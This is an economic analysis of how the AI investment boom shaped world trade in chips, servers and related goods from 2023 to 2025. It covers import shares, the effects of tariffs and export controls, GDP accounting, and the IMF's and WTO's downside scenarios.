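Over the past year, SK hynix's factories in Icheon and Cheongju sent 50% of their memory exports to Taiwan and 41% to China and Hong Kong. Yet customers in the United States accounted for 69% of the company's revenue last year. The figures are not fully comparable, because the first covers shipments from two sites and the second covers the company's sales. Still, HBM sent through Taiwan can't fully explain the gap, so American customers probably also pay for much of the memory that goes to China. SK hynix is a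 leading supplier of HBM, and American customers may account for a larger share of its sales than of other South Korean exporters' sales.

China remains a large market. Its share of AI-related exports fell because sales to other places grew faster. South Korea's exports of information and communications technology to mainland China and Hong Kong rose 213.1% in October 2026, to $27.21 billion, according to Global Times. That was about 39% of the country's exports in that category. The 39% does not contradict the Bank of Korea's 26.8%, because it covers a broader category of goods and includes Hong Kong.

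According to the study, the boom could weaken if US technology companies cut investment, memory prices fall, production hubs abroad suffer disruptions, or key equipment and materials run short. Focus Taiwan reported in *Economists see AI boom sustaining Taiwan growth, urge diversification* (2026) that economists at the Bangkok meetings urged Taiwan to use the boom to diversify so that it relies less on one industry.

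Bank of Korea economists suggest that South Korea expand beyond memory into packaging and testing, other kinds of chips, and server components. This would reduce the country's dependence on memory prices and Taiwanese packaging. It would do less to reduce its dependence on American buyers, because most of the companies that need server components already buy its memory.

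## Which economies import the hardware

The United States and China accounted for more than 75% of net imports of AI-related computing hardware in 2025 and for 57% of the data centers built since 2024, according to the October WEO. News accounts of the WEO give only these combined figures, but US Federal Reserve data allow a rough comparison of the two countries.

### What the 75% and 57% measure

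The 75% is a share of world net imports, so it excludes economies that export more AI hardware than they import, even if their data centers buy many servers.

The product list also affects the result. The IMF's July *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) lists eleven customs codes for AI hardware. Four cover servers, storage drives, GPU boards and computer parts, two cover processors and memory chips, and five cover chip-making machines and their parts. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, describes the October category as computer chips and other AI-related equipment, which fits this list. IMF economists may have dropped the machines by October, when they used the term "computing hardware". But if the list stayed the same, the 75% includes chip-making machines and memory for phones, which don't go into data centers.

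The 57% is a share of new data centers worldwide. IANS quotes the figure without saying whether IMF economists counted buildings, electrical capacity or computing power. A count of buildings would give a small server hall the same weight as a campus with 100,000 GPUs.

The United States and China have a much higher share when it is measured by computing power. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026) gives estimates by the research group Epoch AI. From the end of 2023 to July 2025, capacity rose from 248 to 1,401 quintillion calculations per second in the United States, from 55 to 359 in China, from 24 to 85 in the European Union and from 51 to 197 elsewhere. The United States and China added 88% of the new capacity, and the United States alone added 69%. Epoch AI's data cover only 10% to 20% of existing capacity and leave out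 many Chinese systems. Even so, the gap between 88% and the IMF's 57% suggests that the IMF's figure counts data centers of all kinds, not AI computing power.

### Comparing the United States and China

The same Federal Reserve data include monthly imports under the three codes that de Soyres and colleagues used for servers, GPU boards and computer parts. The table compares January to July of each year because the data end in July 2025.

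| Importer | January to July 2023 | January to July 2025 | Growth | Share of world increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $38.8 billion | $129.9 billion | 234% | 49% |
| China and Hong Kong | $29.7 billion | $80.3 billion | 170% | 27% |
| Mexico | $7.5 billion | $20.8 billion | 178% | 7% |
| European Union | $16.9 billion | $26.4 billion | 56% | 5% |
| All others | $41.8 billion | $64.7 billion | 55% | 12% |
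| **World** | **$134.7 billion** | **$322.0 billion** | **139%** | **100%** |

The United States, China and Hong Kong together took 51% of these imports in 2023 and 65% in 2025. These are gross figures, so they include goods that an importer later sold abroad. In each of the first two quarters of 2025, China and Hong Kong's exports under the three codes were worth about 0.4% of their GDP, or roughly $39 billion over the half-year. They imported $71 billion over the same period, so their net imports were about $32 billion.

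The United States imported $106 billion of these goods in the same half-year. Its net imports could be as low as China's only if it had exported more than $70 billion of them, which is implausible. On this narrow list, the United States is clearly the larger net importer.

Counting chips shipped on their own, as a list like the IMF's does, could make China rather than the United States the larger net importer, even though American companies are building far more AI computing capacity. Chinese customs recorded about $386 billion of integrated-circuit imports in 2024 and about $160 billion of exports, a gap of about $226 billion. The US deficit in electronics, the group that contains semiconductors, was only about $12 billion in 2025. That was 3% of the country's record $414.6 billion deficit in advanced technology products, according to the think tank México, ¿cómo vamos? (2026). Information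 and communications equipment accounted for more than 75%, though that group also includes phones and laptops.

### Servers for American data centers

Most of the growth in US imports came from a few companies' spending on data centers. Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta rose from about $150 billion in 2023 to about $400 billion in 2025, according to their financial reports. De Soyres and colleagues put expected US data-center spending for 2025 at more than $500 billion.

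Technology companies usually order their servers from manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, which ship them from Taiwan or Mexico. Customs offices don't publish the name of the data center's owner, so trade data can't show how much each company imported.

The totals are at least consistent with this explanation. US imports under the three codes were $74 billion in 2023 and $128 billion in 2024. At the average pace of the first seven months of 2025, they would have reached about $223 billion that year, roughly $149 billion more than in 2023. That is about three-fifths of the increase in the four companies' capital spending. The comparison is loose because the companies also build warehouses and foreign data centers, and many other American businesses buy servers.

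Taiwan supplied more than half of the increase in US imports between the first seven months of 2023 and the same months of 2025.

| US imports from Taiwan | January to July 2023 | January to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and other processing units (8471.50) | $2.8 billion | $27.6 billion |
| GPU boards and other computer units (8471.80) | $1.6 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Computer parts, including graphics cards (8473.30) | $7.0 billion | $23.0 billion |
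| **Total** | **$11.4 billion** | **$59.4 billion** |

Imports under the server code rose tenfold. Much of that increase came between April and July 2025, when imports rose from $2.1 billion to $8.9 billion. Taiwan's share of US imports under all three codes rose from 29% to 46%.

Mexico was the other main supplier. Its exports to the United States under these codes equaled 4.5% of its GDP in the second quarter of 2025, up from 1.5% two years earlier. The 2025 figure is roughly $20 billion, or a third of US imports under these codes that quarter, while Taiwan supplied about half. Mexico passed Taiwan as the largest exporter of AI servers to the United States in 2026, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*, and servers are now close to cars as Mexico's largest export to the United States.

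Despite this change, most of the value in Mexican servers comes from Taiwan, China and the United States, according to *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* (2026). In the second quarter of 2025, Mexico imported $11 billion of goods under the same three codes, more than half the value of what it sold to the United States. The Mexican bank Banamex also sees the boom as deeper manufacturing integration, not as a loss of Taiwan's industrial lead. Foxconn is building one of the world's largest AI server factories near Guadalajara.

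### A broader count of US imports

Waugh's study of US trade, *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a large language model to sort more than 18,000 ten-digit product codes by their relevance to building and running AI infrastructure. The model rated 645 of them highly relevant, including codes for cooling equipment, electrical equipment and refined copper as well as servers. US imports under these codes grew 73% from 2023 to 2025, while imports of unrelated products grew 3%. AI-related products rose from 15% of US imports to 23%, according to Axios.

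*Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026) reports that Taiwan and Mexico each supplied about a quarter. Mexico matters more on this list than on a list of chips because it also makes electrical, cooling and network equipment. Mainland China supplied less than 10%, behind Vietnam and Thailand.

The dollar value of these imports is uncertain. Horwich puts it at $379 billion for 2025, but total US goods imports were about $3.4 trillion, so a 23% share would be about $780 billion. The higher figure fits better with Waugh's estimate that the US goods deficit would have been nearly $200 billion smaller in 2025 without the AI boom. If AI-related imports had grown 73% since 2023 to reach $379 billion, they would have increased by only about $160 billion.

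Copper and cooling equipment have many uses outside data centers, and a language model can misjudge which products are relevant. Waugh got similar results after rewording the model's instructions and when using a simpler matching method that didn't use a language model. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on the wording of the instructions, but these checks don't show whether the imported copper was used in data centers.

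### Why an imported server doesn't raise US GDP

Economists calculate GDP, the value of what an economy produces, by adding up spending and then subtracting imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose an American company imports a server for $1 million. Investment and imports both rise by $1 million, so GDP stays the same. Imports are subtracted in calculating GDP because the foreign product is already counted in investment, not because imports shrink the economy.

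A data center as a whole does raise GDP, because American workers and companies supply part of it. If one costs $100 million, including $60 million of imported hardware, it adds $40 million to GDP.

| Spending | Investment | Imports | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported servers and chips | $60 million | $60 million | None |
| Construction and US-made equipment | $40 million | None | +$40 million |
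| **Total** | **$100 million** | **$60 million** | **+$40 million** |

A March essay in the IMF's magazine (IMF, 2026) attributed a large share of US GDP growth to AI-related investment. Such estimates depend on whether the economist has subtracted imports. If AI investment adds one percentage point to growth before imports are subtracted, and 60% of that investment goes to imports, its direct contribution is 0.4 points.

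Timing can distort quarterly GDP figures. If the $1 million server arrives in March and waits in a warehouse until May, inventories rise by $1 million in the first quarter, offsetting the import. In the second quarter, inventories fall by $1 million and equipment investment rises by the same amount. GDP should be unaffected in both quarters. But statisticians measure imports from customs records and inventories largely from surveys. If the surveys miss the stored server, measured GDP is $1 million too low in the first quarter and $1 million too high in the second.

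The whole price is also counted as foreign income in the example. If $400,000 of it pays Nvidia for chip design and statisticians record that as an American export, US GDP rises by $400,000. The server can raise GDP again in later years, when its owner uses it to sell computing services.

Imports of AI hardware need not widen the overall US external deficit either. Waugh's $200 billion estimate removes AI-related trade from the accounts and holds everything else constant. In the IMF's *External Sector Report*, Allen, Caruso Bloeck and colleagues (2026) instead compare what each country saves with what it invests. They find that the US current account deficit, which also covers services and investment income, narrowed somewhat in 2025 despite higher technology investment. Public saving rose, partly because of tariff revenue, and overall investment fell. The boom did change where Americans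 bought their goods, with US imports from Taiwan, South Korea and Japan increasing significantly.

### Chips that stay in China and chips that leave

The IMF's net import figure doesn't separate chips for Chinese data centers from chips that Chinese factories put into other products. China's net imports of integrated circuits were about $226 billion in 2024. Its net imports under the server, board and parts codes were $32 billion in the first half of 2025, or about $64 billion at an annual rate. On a product list that includes loose chips, most of China's net imports are therefore probably chips rather than servers, and many of those chips go into phones, cars and appliances.

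Chinese customs records partly separate the uses. They distinguish ordinary trade from processing trade, in which a factory imports parts duty-free on condition that it exports the finished product. A memory chip imported under processing trade almost certainly leaves China again, but one imported under ordinary trade could end up in a domestic data center, a phone for a Chinese buyer or a laptop for export. The processing trade figures therefore give a minimum for the chips that leave China but don't show how many stay.

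Server imports reflect data-center demand more clearly, but they exclude servers that Chinese manufacturers build from imported chips for customers in China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese computing capacity grew more than sixfold from the end of 2023 to July 2025, which shows that domestic demand was substantial but not how much of the hardware was imported.

China imports AI hardware while running the world's largest current account surplus. Allen and colleagues report that this surplus grew by about $300 billion in 2025. A country can be a large net importer of chips and servers while selling far more of everything else than it buys.

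### How export controls change the figures

Since October 2022, the United States has required licenses to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules also apply to many chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because their design or production relies on American technology. China's recorded imports therefore depend on what sellers are allowed to ship as well as what Chinese companies want to buy.

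Imports can rise before expected restrictions and fall afterward. China and Hong Kong's imports under the three codes rose from $8.8 billion in February 2025 to $18.7 billion in March, then fell to $9.4 billion by July. De Soyres and colleagues attribute the rise to probable front-loading, and the fall to geopolitical tensions and restrictions on high-tech exports. In April the US government had begun requiring export licenses for the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier rules. Chinese demand was lower than the annualized March figure would suggest, and may have been higher than the July figure implies.

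Export controls can also shift Chinese demand to other product codes. A company that cannot buy an Nvidia GPU may buy a Chinese processor instead, so the GPU import disappears from the data. But the Chinese chip maker may need to import machines and memory, which would offset part of the lost trade if the product list includes them. Smuggling has a less predictable effect because a smuggler may misstate the product or its destination.

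Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. If a data center in Malaysia imports servers and rents them to a Chinese AI company, Chinese demand increases trade in AI hardware without adding to China's own imports.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, too late to affect trade in 2023 to 2025, targets this arrangement. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a November 2026 article by the law firm Morrison Foerster. If the US government refuses licenses, host countries such as Malaysia may import fewer servers, though their imports may hardly change if the operators find customers outside China.

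On the day the rule took effect, the IMF's second-in-command, Dan Katz, said in CNA's *Returns on AI investments may matter more for Asia's growth* (2026) that the AI investment boom would last only if companies earned sufficient returns. For the economies that supply the hardware, a spending cut by American buyers could matter more than tighter limits on sales to China.

### The remaining importers

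Most other economies import much less AI hardware. EU imports under the three codes rose 56% between the first seven months of 2023 and the same months of 2025, but the EU's share of the world total fell from 13% to 8%. According to Epoch AI's data on announced projects, EU computing capacity would reach 258 quintillion calculations per second by the end of 2026, compared with 9,972 quintillion in the United States.

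In a speech before the October meetings, Georgieva said India, China and the United States are all net importers of AI hardware and important participants in the construction boom, according to 中国证券报. IANS reports that India's growth still depends mainly on domestic demand and services.

Imports by Southeast Asian countries that host data centers are harder to see in the net figures. The IMF's July update credits data-center activity with supporting growth in Malaysia, but the country remains one of the four largest net exporters of AI hardware. When a Malaysian data center imports $1 billion of servers, Malaysia's net exports fall by $1 billion, and the purchase does not appear in world net imports. The IMF's 75% would therefore be lower if it measured every economy's purchases for its own use.

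Gulf countries had a larger role in plans than in trade up to 2025. De Soyres and colleagues point to notable planned expansions in Asia and the Middle East. Epoch AI's total for existing and announced capacity outside the United States, the EU and China rises from about 197 in July 2025 to 1,295 at the end of 2026 and more than 32,000 by 2030. These totals reflect announcements rather than forecasts, and the war may delay projects in the Gulf. Xinhua reports that the IMF expects Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3% in 2026 and those of Kuwait and Qatar by more than 10%. Gulf buyers also need American licenses for the most advanced chips.

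Low-income countries import little of this hardware. In the same speech, covered in *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt* (Kurtenbach, 2026), Georgieva said the boom is bypassing most countries outside a group with strong technology industries. Seven of the ten leading economies for AI-related trade are in the Asia-Pacific region. In sub-Saharan Africa, even some larger economies with improving finances are largely absent from the technology upswing, according to the IMF's July update.

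The AI boom can also affect prices in countries that import few servers. Georgieva said that AI is raising demand for energy and pushing up the cost of fuel, fertilizer and food. A low-income country that imports all three can face a higher import bill even if it has no AI data centers.

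## Whether AI investment caused the rise, and what a reversal would do

AI investment very probably caused a large part of the growth in trade between 2023 and 2025, but somewhat less than AI-related goods' share of that growth suggests. That share is calculated by comparing actual trade in the two years. Measuring what AI investment caused requires comparing actual trade with the trade that would have taken place without it, which nobody can observe.

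Tenreyro seems to be making that second comparison. According to AFP's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026), Tenreyro noted the 8.3% rise and said it would be closer to 4.6% without AI-related products, so the calculation is Tenreyro's own, which Sputnik's account had left unclear. But 4.6% seems to be the growth of all other trade. It equals growth without the AI boom only if AI-related goods would otherwise have grown 4.6% too and the boom had no effect on other trade.

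The causal argument has three premises:

1. Spending on AI data centers raised demand for hardware.
2. A few economies make most of the hardware and many of the buyers are elsewhere, so higher demand leads to more trade.
3. Without that demand, total trade would have grown less.

### Demand for hardware

The evidence for the first premise is strong. US investment in information technology reached its highest share of output since 2001, according to Eastern Mirror's *Global economy shrugs off tariff shock*, which reports the IMF's January 2026 forecasts. Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, expects AI investment to exceed what was spent building the railroads, the electricity grid and the internet.

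Prices help show whether demand or supply drove the increase. Higher demand usually raises both prices and quantities, while lower production costs raise quantities but reduce prices. The ECB estimates that AI hardware prices rose about 10% in 2025. Quantities also grew that year, which suggests that demand drove the increase. The October WEO also describes AI investment as a positive demand shock visible in trade flows.

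Supply also mattered, because AI investment was partly a result of better hardware. Each generation of GPUs does more calculations per dollar, so the price of computing may have fallen while the price of a GPU rose. Better chips also made larger AI models practical, which gave companies a reason to invest.

By Waugh's count, US imports of AI-related products grew 73% from 2023 to 2025, while imports of unrelated products grew 3%. A general recovery in trade would have raised both. But the gap probably overstates the effect of AI, because US tariffs held back imports of many unrelated products in 2025.

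### From demand to trade

The second premise depends on where companies use the hardware as well as where they make it. Taiwan and South Korea are the main net exporters, while most of the new AI computing capacity is in the United States, so buying more hardware increases trade. If Taiwan made all the world's servers and housed all the world's data centers, a boom in servers would add nothing to trade in servers. Parts cross several borders before the finished server reaches a data center, so a dollar spent on a server can add more than a dollar to gross trade.

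Much AI spending does not appear in trade statistics. Land, construction work and electricity are mostly local, and a Chinese data center that uses Chinese processors may import only some of the components. Oxford Economics' *How trade shapes the winners and losers of AI boom* (2026) argues that AI affects trade less as a digital technology than as an investment cycle that uses a lot of capital and raw materials. On this view, the quality of companies' AI models affects trade only if it changes how much they spend on equipment.

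The growth in US hardware imports leaves little doubt that the second premise holds for 2023 to 2025. New chip and server factories in the United States could weaken it in later years.

### Trade without the boom

The third premise is the hardest to test. The effect of the boom on total trade growth, in percentage points, is:

effect = *w*(*g* − *g*₀) + (1 − *w*)(*h* − *h*₀)

Here *w* is AI-related goods' share of trade in 2023, *g* is their growth and *h* is the growth of all other trade. The IMF's figures imply a *w* of 15% and give a *g* of 29% and an *h* of 4.6%. The terms *g*₀ and *h*₀ are what *g* and *h* would have been without the boom, so any values for them are assumptions.

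| AI-related goods' growth without the boom | Other trade's growth without the boom | Total growth without the boom | Effect of the boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.6% | 3.9% | 4.4 points |
| 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 3.7 points |
| 10% | 4.6% | 5.4% | 2.9 points |
| 10% | 5.6% | 6.3% | 2.0 points |
| 10% | 3.6% | 4.6% | 3.7 points |

The first row matches the accounting contribution of 4.4 points, which amounts to assuming that trade in chips and computers would not have grown at all. The second row matches Tenreyro's comparison. The fourth row is the case where the boom held back other trade, and the fifth is the case where it helped other trade grow.

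The effect is positive in every row. With *g*₀ at 10%, it would be zero only if other trade would have grown about 8% without the boom, far faster than it did. The third premise is therefore reliable about the direction of the effect, but the size could easily vary by a factor of two.

### Recovery from a weak 2023

The recovery from the weak trade of 2023 is a direct alternative to the AI explanation, because it would have raised trade in chips and computers even if nobody had built an AI data center. In the formula, the recovery raises *g*₀.

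About two-fifths of the increase in South Korea's chip exports from 2023 to 2025 only made up for the earlier fall. If the same fraction applied to all AI-related goods, recovery would account for about 12 percentage points of their 29% growth. Memory chip sales had fallen unusually far, so the true figure is probably lower, and the 10% allowed for recovery in the table is already generous.

The recovery also explains part of the growth in other trade. This doesn't reduce the growth that could be attributed to AI, because it is part of the 4.6% that remains after AI-related goods are excluded.

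### Front-loading before the 2025 tariffs

Front-loading affects the timing of imports more than the amount. A US store that expects a tariff in April may buy its summer stock in March. Imports then rise in March and fall later, and if the fall also comes in 2025, the total for the year hardly changes. Front-loading raises the 2025 total only if companies bring forward purchases from 2026 or hold larger stocks.

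According to the United Nations economic affairs department's *Global Economic Outlook* (2026), early shipments and inventory buildup helped the world economy withstand the tariffs of 2025, as did solid consumer demand, supported by lower interest rates and stable labor markets.

The WTO's volume figures suggest that part of the early buying reversed within the year. Goods trade grew 4.9% in the first half of 2025 and 4.2% in the full year, which implies about 3.5% in the second half. Revisions could explain some of this slowdown, because the first-half figure is a year older than the full-year one.

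There is less evidence that companies moved much of their 2026 trade forward into 2025. If they had, trade in early 2026 should have been weak, especially compared with the high level of early 2025. Instead, Xinhua reported that goods trade volume grew 3.5% in the first half of 2026, exceeding the WTO's expectations despite the war. Front-loading therefore explains the timing of trade in 2025 well, but it is a poor explanation for most of the two-year rise.

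Front-loading explains some of the growth in trade in goods other than AI hardware, such as medicines and gold, so it is compatible with the AI explanation. The two explanations overlap for servers, because a company that imports servers early to avoid a tariff is still buying them to meet AI demand.

### Tariff exemptions for chips and servers

On 11 April 2025, the US government exempted computers, chips and chip-making machines from the "reciprocal" tariffs it had announced nine days earlier. The exemption covered all three codes that de Soyres and colleagues use to count AI hardware. Some earlier tariffs on Chinese goods still applied.

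The tariff exemption can't explain the growth since 2023 by itself, because it only kept tariff treatment roughly the same as in 2023. It did protect existing trade from a new cost. With a 20% tariff, a $200,000 imported server would have cost its buyer $240,000, and some buyers would have ordered fewer.

The timing supports this. US imports under the three codes rose from $74 billion in 2023 to $128 billion in 2024, before the new tariffs or the exemption existed. Imports also grew strongly in China and the European Union, where the US exemption had no direct effect.

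The tariff exemption helped trade in AI hardware, as did AI demand. It also makes AI hardware's share of growth look larger, because tariffs slowed trade in other products. Importers may also have had a reason to declare borderline goods under an exempt code, which would count some ordinary equipment as AI hardware.

Tariffs did less damage than forecasters had feared. At the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Press Briefing* (2026) in April, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the chief economist, said 2025 ended well partly because US tariffs were lower than announced. He also credited government support in some countries, favorable financial conditions and the technology boom.

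The effects of AI investment on trade are hard to separate from those of financial conditions. Cheap credit and rising share prices helped companies pay for data centers, and enthusiasm about AI helped raise share prices. Cheap credit also supported purchases of cars, machinery and other traded goods. Some of the growth in AI hardware trade and in other trade therefore had the same cause.

### Rerouted trade

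In the October WEO box "Where Did Displaced Trade Go?", IMF economists look at how exporters changed their destinations, by region and for selected sectors. A year earlier, the IMF's *Global Economic Outlook Shows Modest Change Amid Policy Shifts and Complex Forces* (2025) said that redirecting exports to Asia and Europe had helped cushion China's economy from tariffs.

Sending goods through an extra country can raise total trade, but replacing one foreign customer with another doesn't. If a Chinese factory sells a $100 lamp to a German store instead of an American one, world trade stays the same. But if it sends the parts to Vietnam for final assembly, they are counted once when they leave China and again when the finished lamp is exported. GPU boards that pass through Mexico on their way to American data centers are also counted twice.

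Longer routes for AI hardware increase the trade that results from each dollar of spending, while longer routes for ordinary goods explain part of the growth in other trade and don't change the effect of AI. Mexico's imports under the three codes, for example, rose by about $13 billion between the first seven months of 2023 and the same months of 2025, or 7% of the world increase. Even if all of that hardware would otherwise have gone straight to the United States, the extra border crossing would explain only that share of the growth in these codes. Routes through Southeast Asia could raise the figure, but rerouting would have to be many times larger to replace AI demand as the main explanation.

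### Whether AI spending displaced other trade

AI companies compete with other buyers for memory, electricity, machines and skilled workers, so their purchases may have reduced trade in other products.

Memory is the clearest case of AI hardware displacing other products. Manufacturers can make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI servers on production lines that would otherwise make ordinary memory. Micron, an American memory company, has said that HBM needs about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Making one gigabyte of HBM can therefore mean making about three fewer gigabytes for phones and laptops.

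The dollar value of exports can rise even when a shortage reduces the quantity sold. Suppose a country exports 100 million phones at $200 each, for $20 billion. If scarce memory raises the price of a phone to $220 and exports fall to 92 million, the value of exports rises 1.2%, to $20.24 billion, while their volume falls 8%.

This displacement was probably small from 2023 to 2025, because most of the increase in memory prices came later. In October 2026, the IMF said the increase was only beginning to show up in core goods prices in some advanced economies.

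Trade in goods outside the AI group sped up along with AI trade, from about 0.9% growth in 2024 to 4.7% in 2025 on the WTO's October figures. If AI spending had displaced a lot of this trade, its growth should have slowed, although it might have been even higher without the boom. AI spending also raises incomes in the economies that supply the hardware, and their workers and companies spend part of that money on imported cars, food and machines. Nobody has measured whether this added more trade than AI spending displaced, so the table above allows for both effects.

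### How a fall in AI spending would affect trade

A fall in AI investment would test whether that investment caused the rise in trade. If it did, exports of chips and servers should fall soon after American companies cut their orders, and total trade should slow.

AI hardware would stop adding to trade growth if spending on it merely leveled off. If companies spend $600 billion on hardware two years in a row, they keep adding computing capacity, but hardware trade doesn't grow. In the table, AI-enabling goods start at 15% of goods trade, the share the WTO expects them to reach in 2026, and the value of other goods trade is assumed to grow 4% the following year.

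| Change in AI hardware trade | Contribution | Growth of total goods trade |
|---|---|---|
| +30% | +4.5 points | 7.9% |
| 0% | None | 3.4% |
| −20% | −3.0 points | 0.4% |
| −40% | −6.0 points | −2.6% |

The rates are invented, and they leave out any effect on trade in other goods. A real downturn could raise or lower that trade. Lower stock prices and tighter credit would reduce demand for other imports, but cheaper memory would help manufacturers of phones and laptops.

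Value would probably fall faster than volume. Scarcity has raised memory prices, and weaker demand would lower them before many factories closed.

A cut in one country's spending would also reduce output in other countries. If an American company cancels the $100 million data center in the earlier GDP example, US GDP falls by about $40 million and foreign exporters lose $60 million in sales. South Korea is especially exposed because American companies buy so much of its memory, directly or through other economies.

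### The IMF's downside scenarios

The IMF's main forecast already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, according to Kurtenbach. It also depends partly on the boom, because strong AI investment led the IMF to raise its growth forecasts for hardware suppliers such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*).

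The autumn forecasts include three scenarios for AI, according to ifeng's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Wall Street Journal* report. In the most favorable, widespread use of AI raises productivity, and the economy grows strongly with little inflation. In another, AI also meets expectations, but chip makers and other suppliers cannot keep up. Inflation and interest rates rise at first, and the productivity gains come later. Trade would then grow more in price than in quantity, much as it did in the first half of 2026.

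In the downside scenario, AI disappoints or AI companies earn much less than investors expect. Investors lose confidence, US investment and Asian exports fall, stock markets plunge and the dollar weakens. World economic growth in 2028 could be up to 1.3 percentage points lower. If growth would otherwise have been 3.4%, the IMF's forecast for 2027, the full reduction would leave it at about 2.1%. ifeng gives no figure for the effect on world trade. IMF economists stress that the scenario isn't a forecast, and they don't rank the three scenarios by likelihood.

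In another IMF projection, reported by AFP, falling AI investment has a much smaller effect, reducing world GDP by 0.4% by 2028. This figure probably comes from the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report*, published the same week, because the passage AFP quotes about a market correction closely matches 潘's summary of that report.

The two numbers also measure different things, since the 0.4% is a gap in the level of GDP and the 1.3 points are a reduction in one year's growth. If growth fell by 1.3 points in 2028 and earlier years were unaffected, GDP that year would be about 1.3% lower, more than three times the gap AFP reports. The 0.4% therefore looks like the result of a milder shock. It matches the effect in an October 2025 scenario, which the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) describes as a moderate correction in AI stock prices with tighter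 financial conditions. The IMF warned then that a sharper fall in real technology investment could have much wider consequences, including a costly shift of workers and capital to other industries.

Financial links could make a fall worse. Georgieva notes that the largest data-center companies' share of investment-grade bond issuance rose from less than 1% to 10% in two years. These companies also invest in AI developers, which then buy computing capacity from them. If one part of this arrangement fails, orders for hardware could drop quickly, and investors around the world who own AI assets would share the losses.

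Economists at Moody's Analytics have warned that a long war could also "puncture" the AI boom by raising energy costs and interest rates, according to AFP. Trade would then slow because of both the war and the fall in AI investment, so the slowdown would be a poor measure of how much trade had depended on AI.

### Oxford Economics' trade model

The consulting firm Oxford Economics looked at trade more directly in February 2026. Its model forecasts trade between pairs of economies in more than 1,200 commodities, covering 99% of world trade. The firm compared its main forecast with two scenarios. In the "AI Boom", high investment led by the United States raises demand for AI-related goods. In the "Tech Downturn", companies cut capital spending and world trade weakens.

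Changes in AI investment affect economies to widely different degrees. The effects are largest for those in the supply chain, from producers of raw materials to makers of finished equipment, and smaller for those with little industry. The product detail is useful because a forecast of total exports would miss a copper exporter's link to data centers. But the downturn scenario assumes a cut in spending, so the exercise estimates who would lose from a fall in AI investment without estimating how likely that fall is.

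### Trade forecasts for 2026 and 2027

WTO economists expect no such fall soon. In October 2026 they forecast that goods trade volume would grow 3.9% in 2026 and 4.1% in 2027, and that services trade would grow 3.3% and 6.4%. Goods trade grew 3.5% in the first half of 2026, so it would have to grow about 4.3% in the second half to reach 3.9% for the year.

Xinhua reports that the 2026 forecast rose because supply chains adapted to the war and AI investment was stronger than expected. Staiger made the point about supply chains in CNA's *WTO lifts global trade outlook as AI boom powers Asian growth* (2026). Other suppliers replaced much of the oil and gas that the Middle East could no longer ship, and world exports of liquefied natural gas fell only 1% even though the region's fell 47%.

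The 2027 forecast depends on a timely end to the war. WTO economists also expect AI investment to continue into 2027, according to 潘. This is compatible with the IMF's assumption that AI demand will moderate, because spending can stay high while growing more slowly.

If AI-enabling goods make up 15% of goods trade and their volume is expected to grow 10% in 2027, they account for 1.5 percentage points of the 4.1% growth forecast for that year. If their trade stopped growing and nothing else changed, total goods trade would grow 2.6%. The 10% is an assumption, and a higher rate would make the forecast more dependent on AI.

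潘 reports that goods exports in 2026 are expected to grow by nearly 10% in Asia and nearly 6% in both North America and Africa, but to stagnate in Europe. A fall in AI spending would hit Asia, which now contributes most to growth in world exports.

### Investment returns and chip curbs

Katz, the IMF's deputy head, thinks returns on AI investment may matter more for Asia's growth than US restrictions on chip sales, CNA reported in November 2026. The trade figures partly support this view. In the first seven months of 2025, the United States imported $130 billion of goods under the three server and computer codes, while China and Hong Kong imported $80 billion. Cutting each by a third would remove about $43 billion of US imports, but only about $27 billion of imports by China and Hong Kong.

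The difference may be larger in practice. When chips are scarce, a supplier that loses a Chinese customer to export controls can often sell to someone else. But if American companies cut their orders because AI earns too little, buyers elsewhere would probably have the same doubts, and Asian suppliers would have few other customers.
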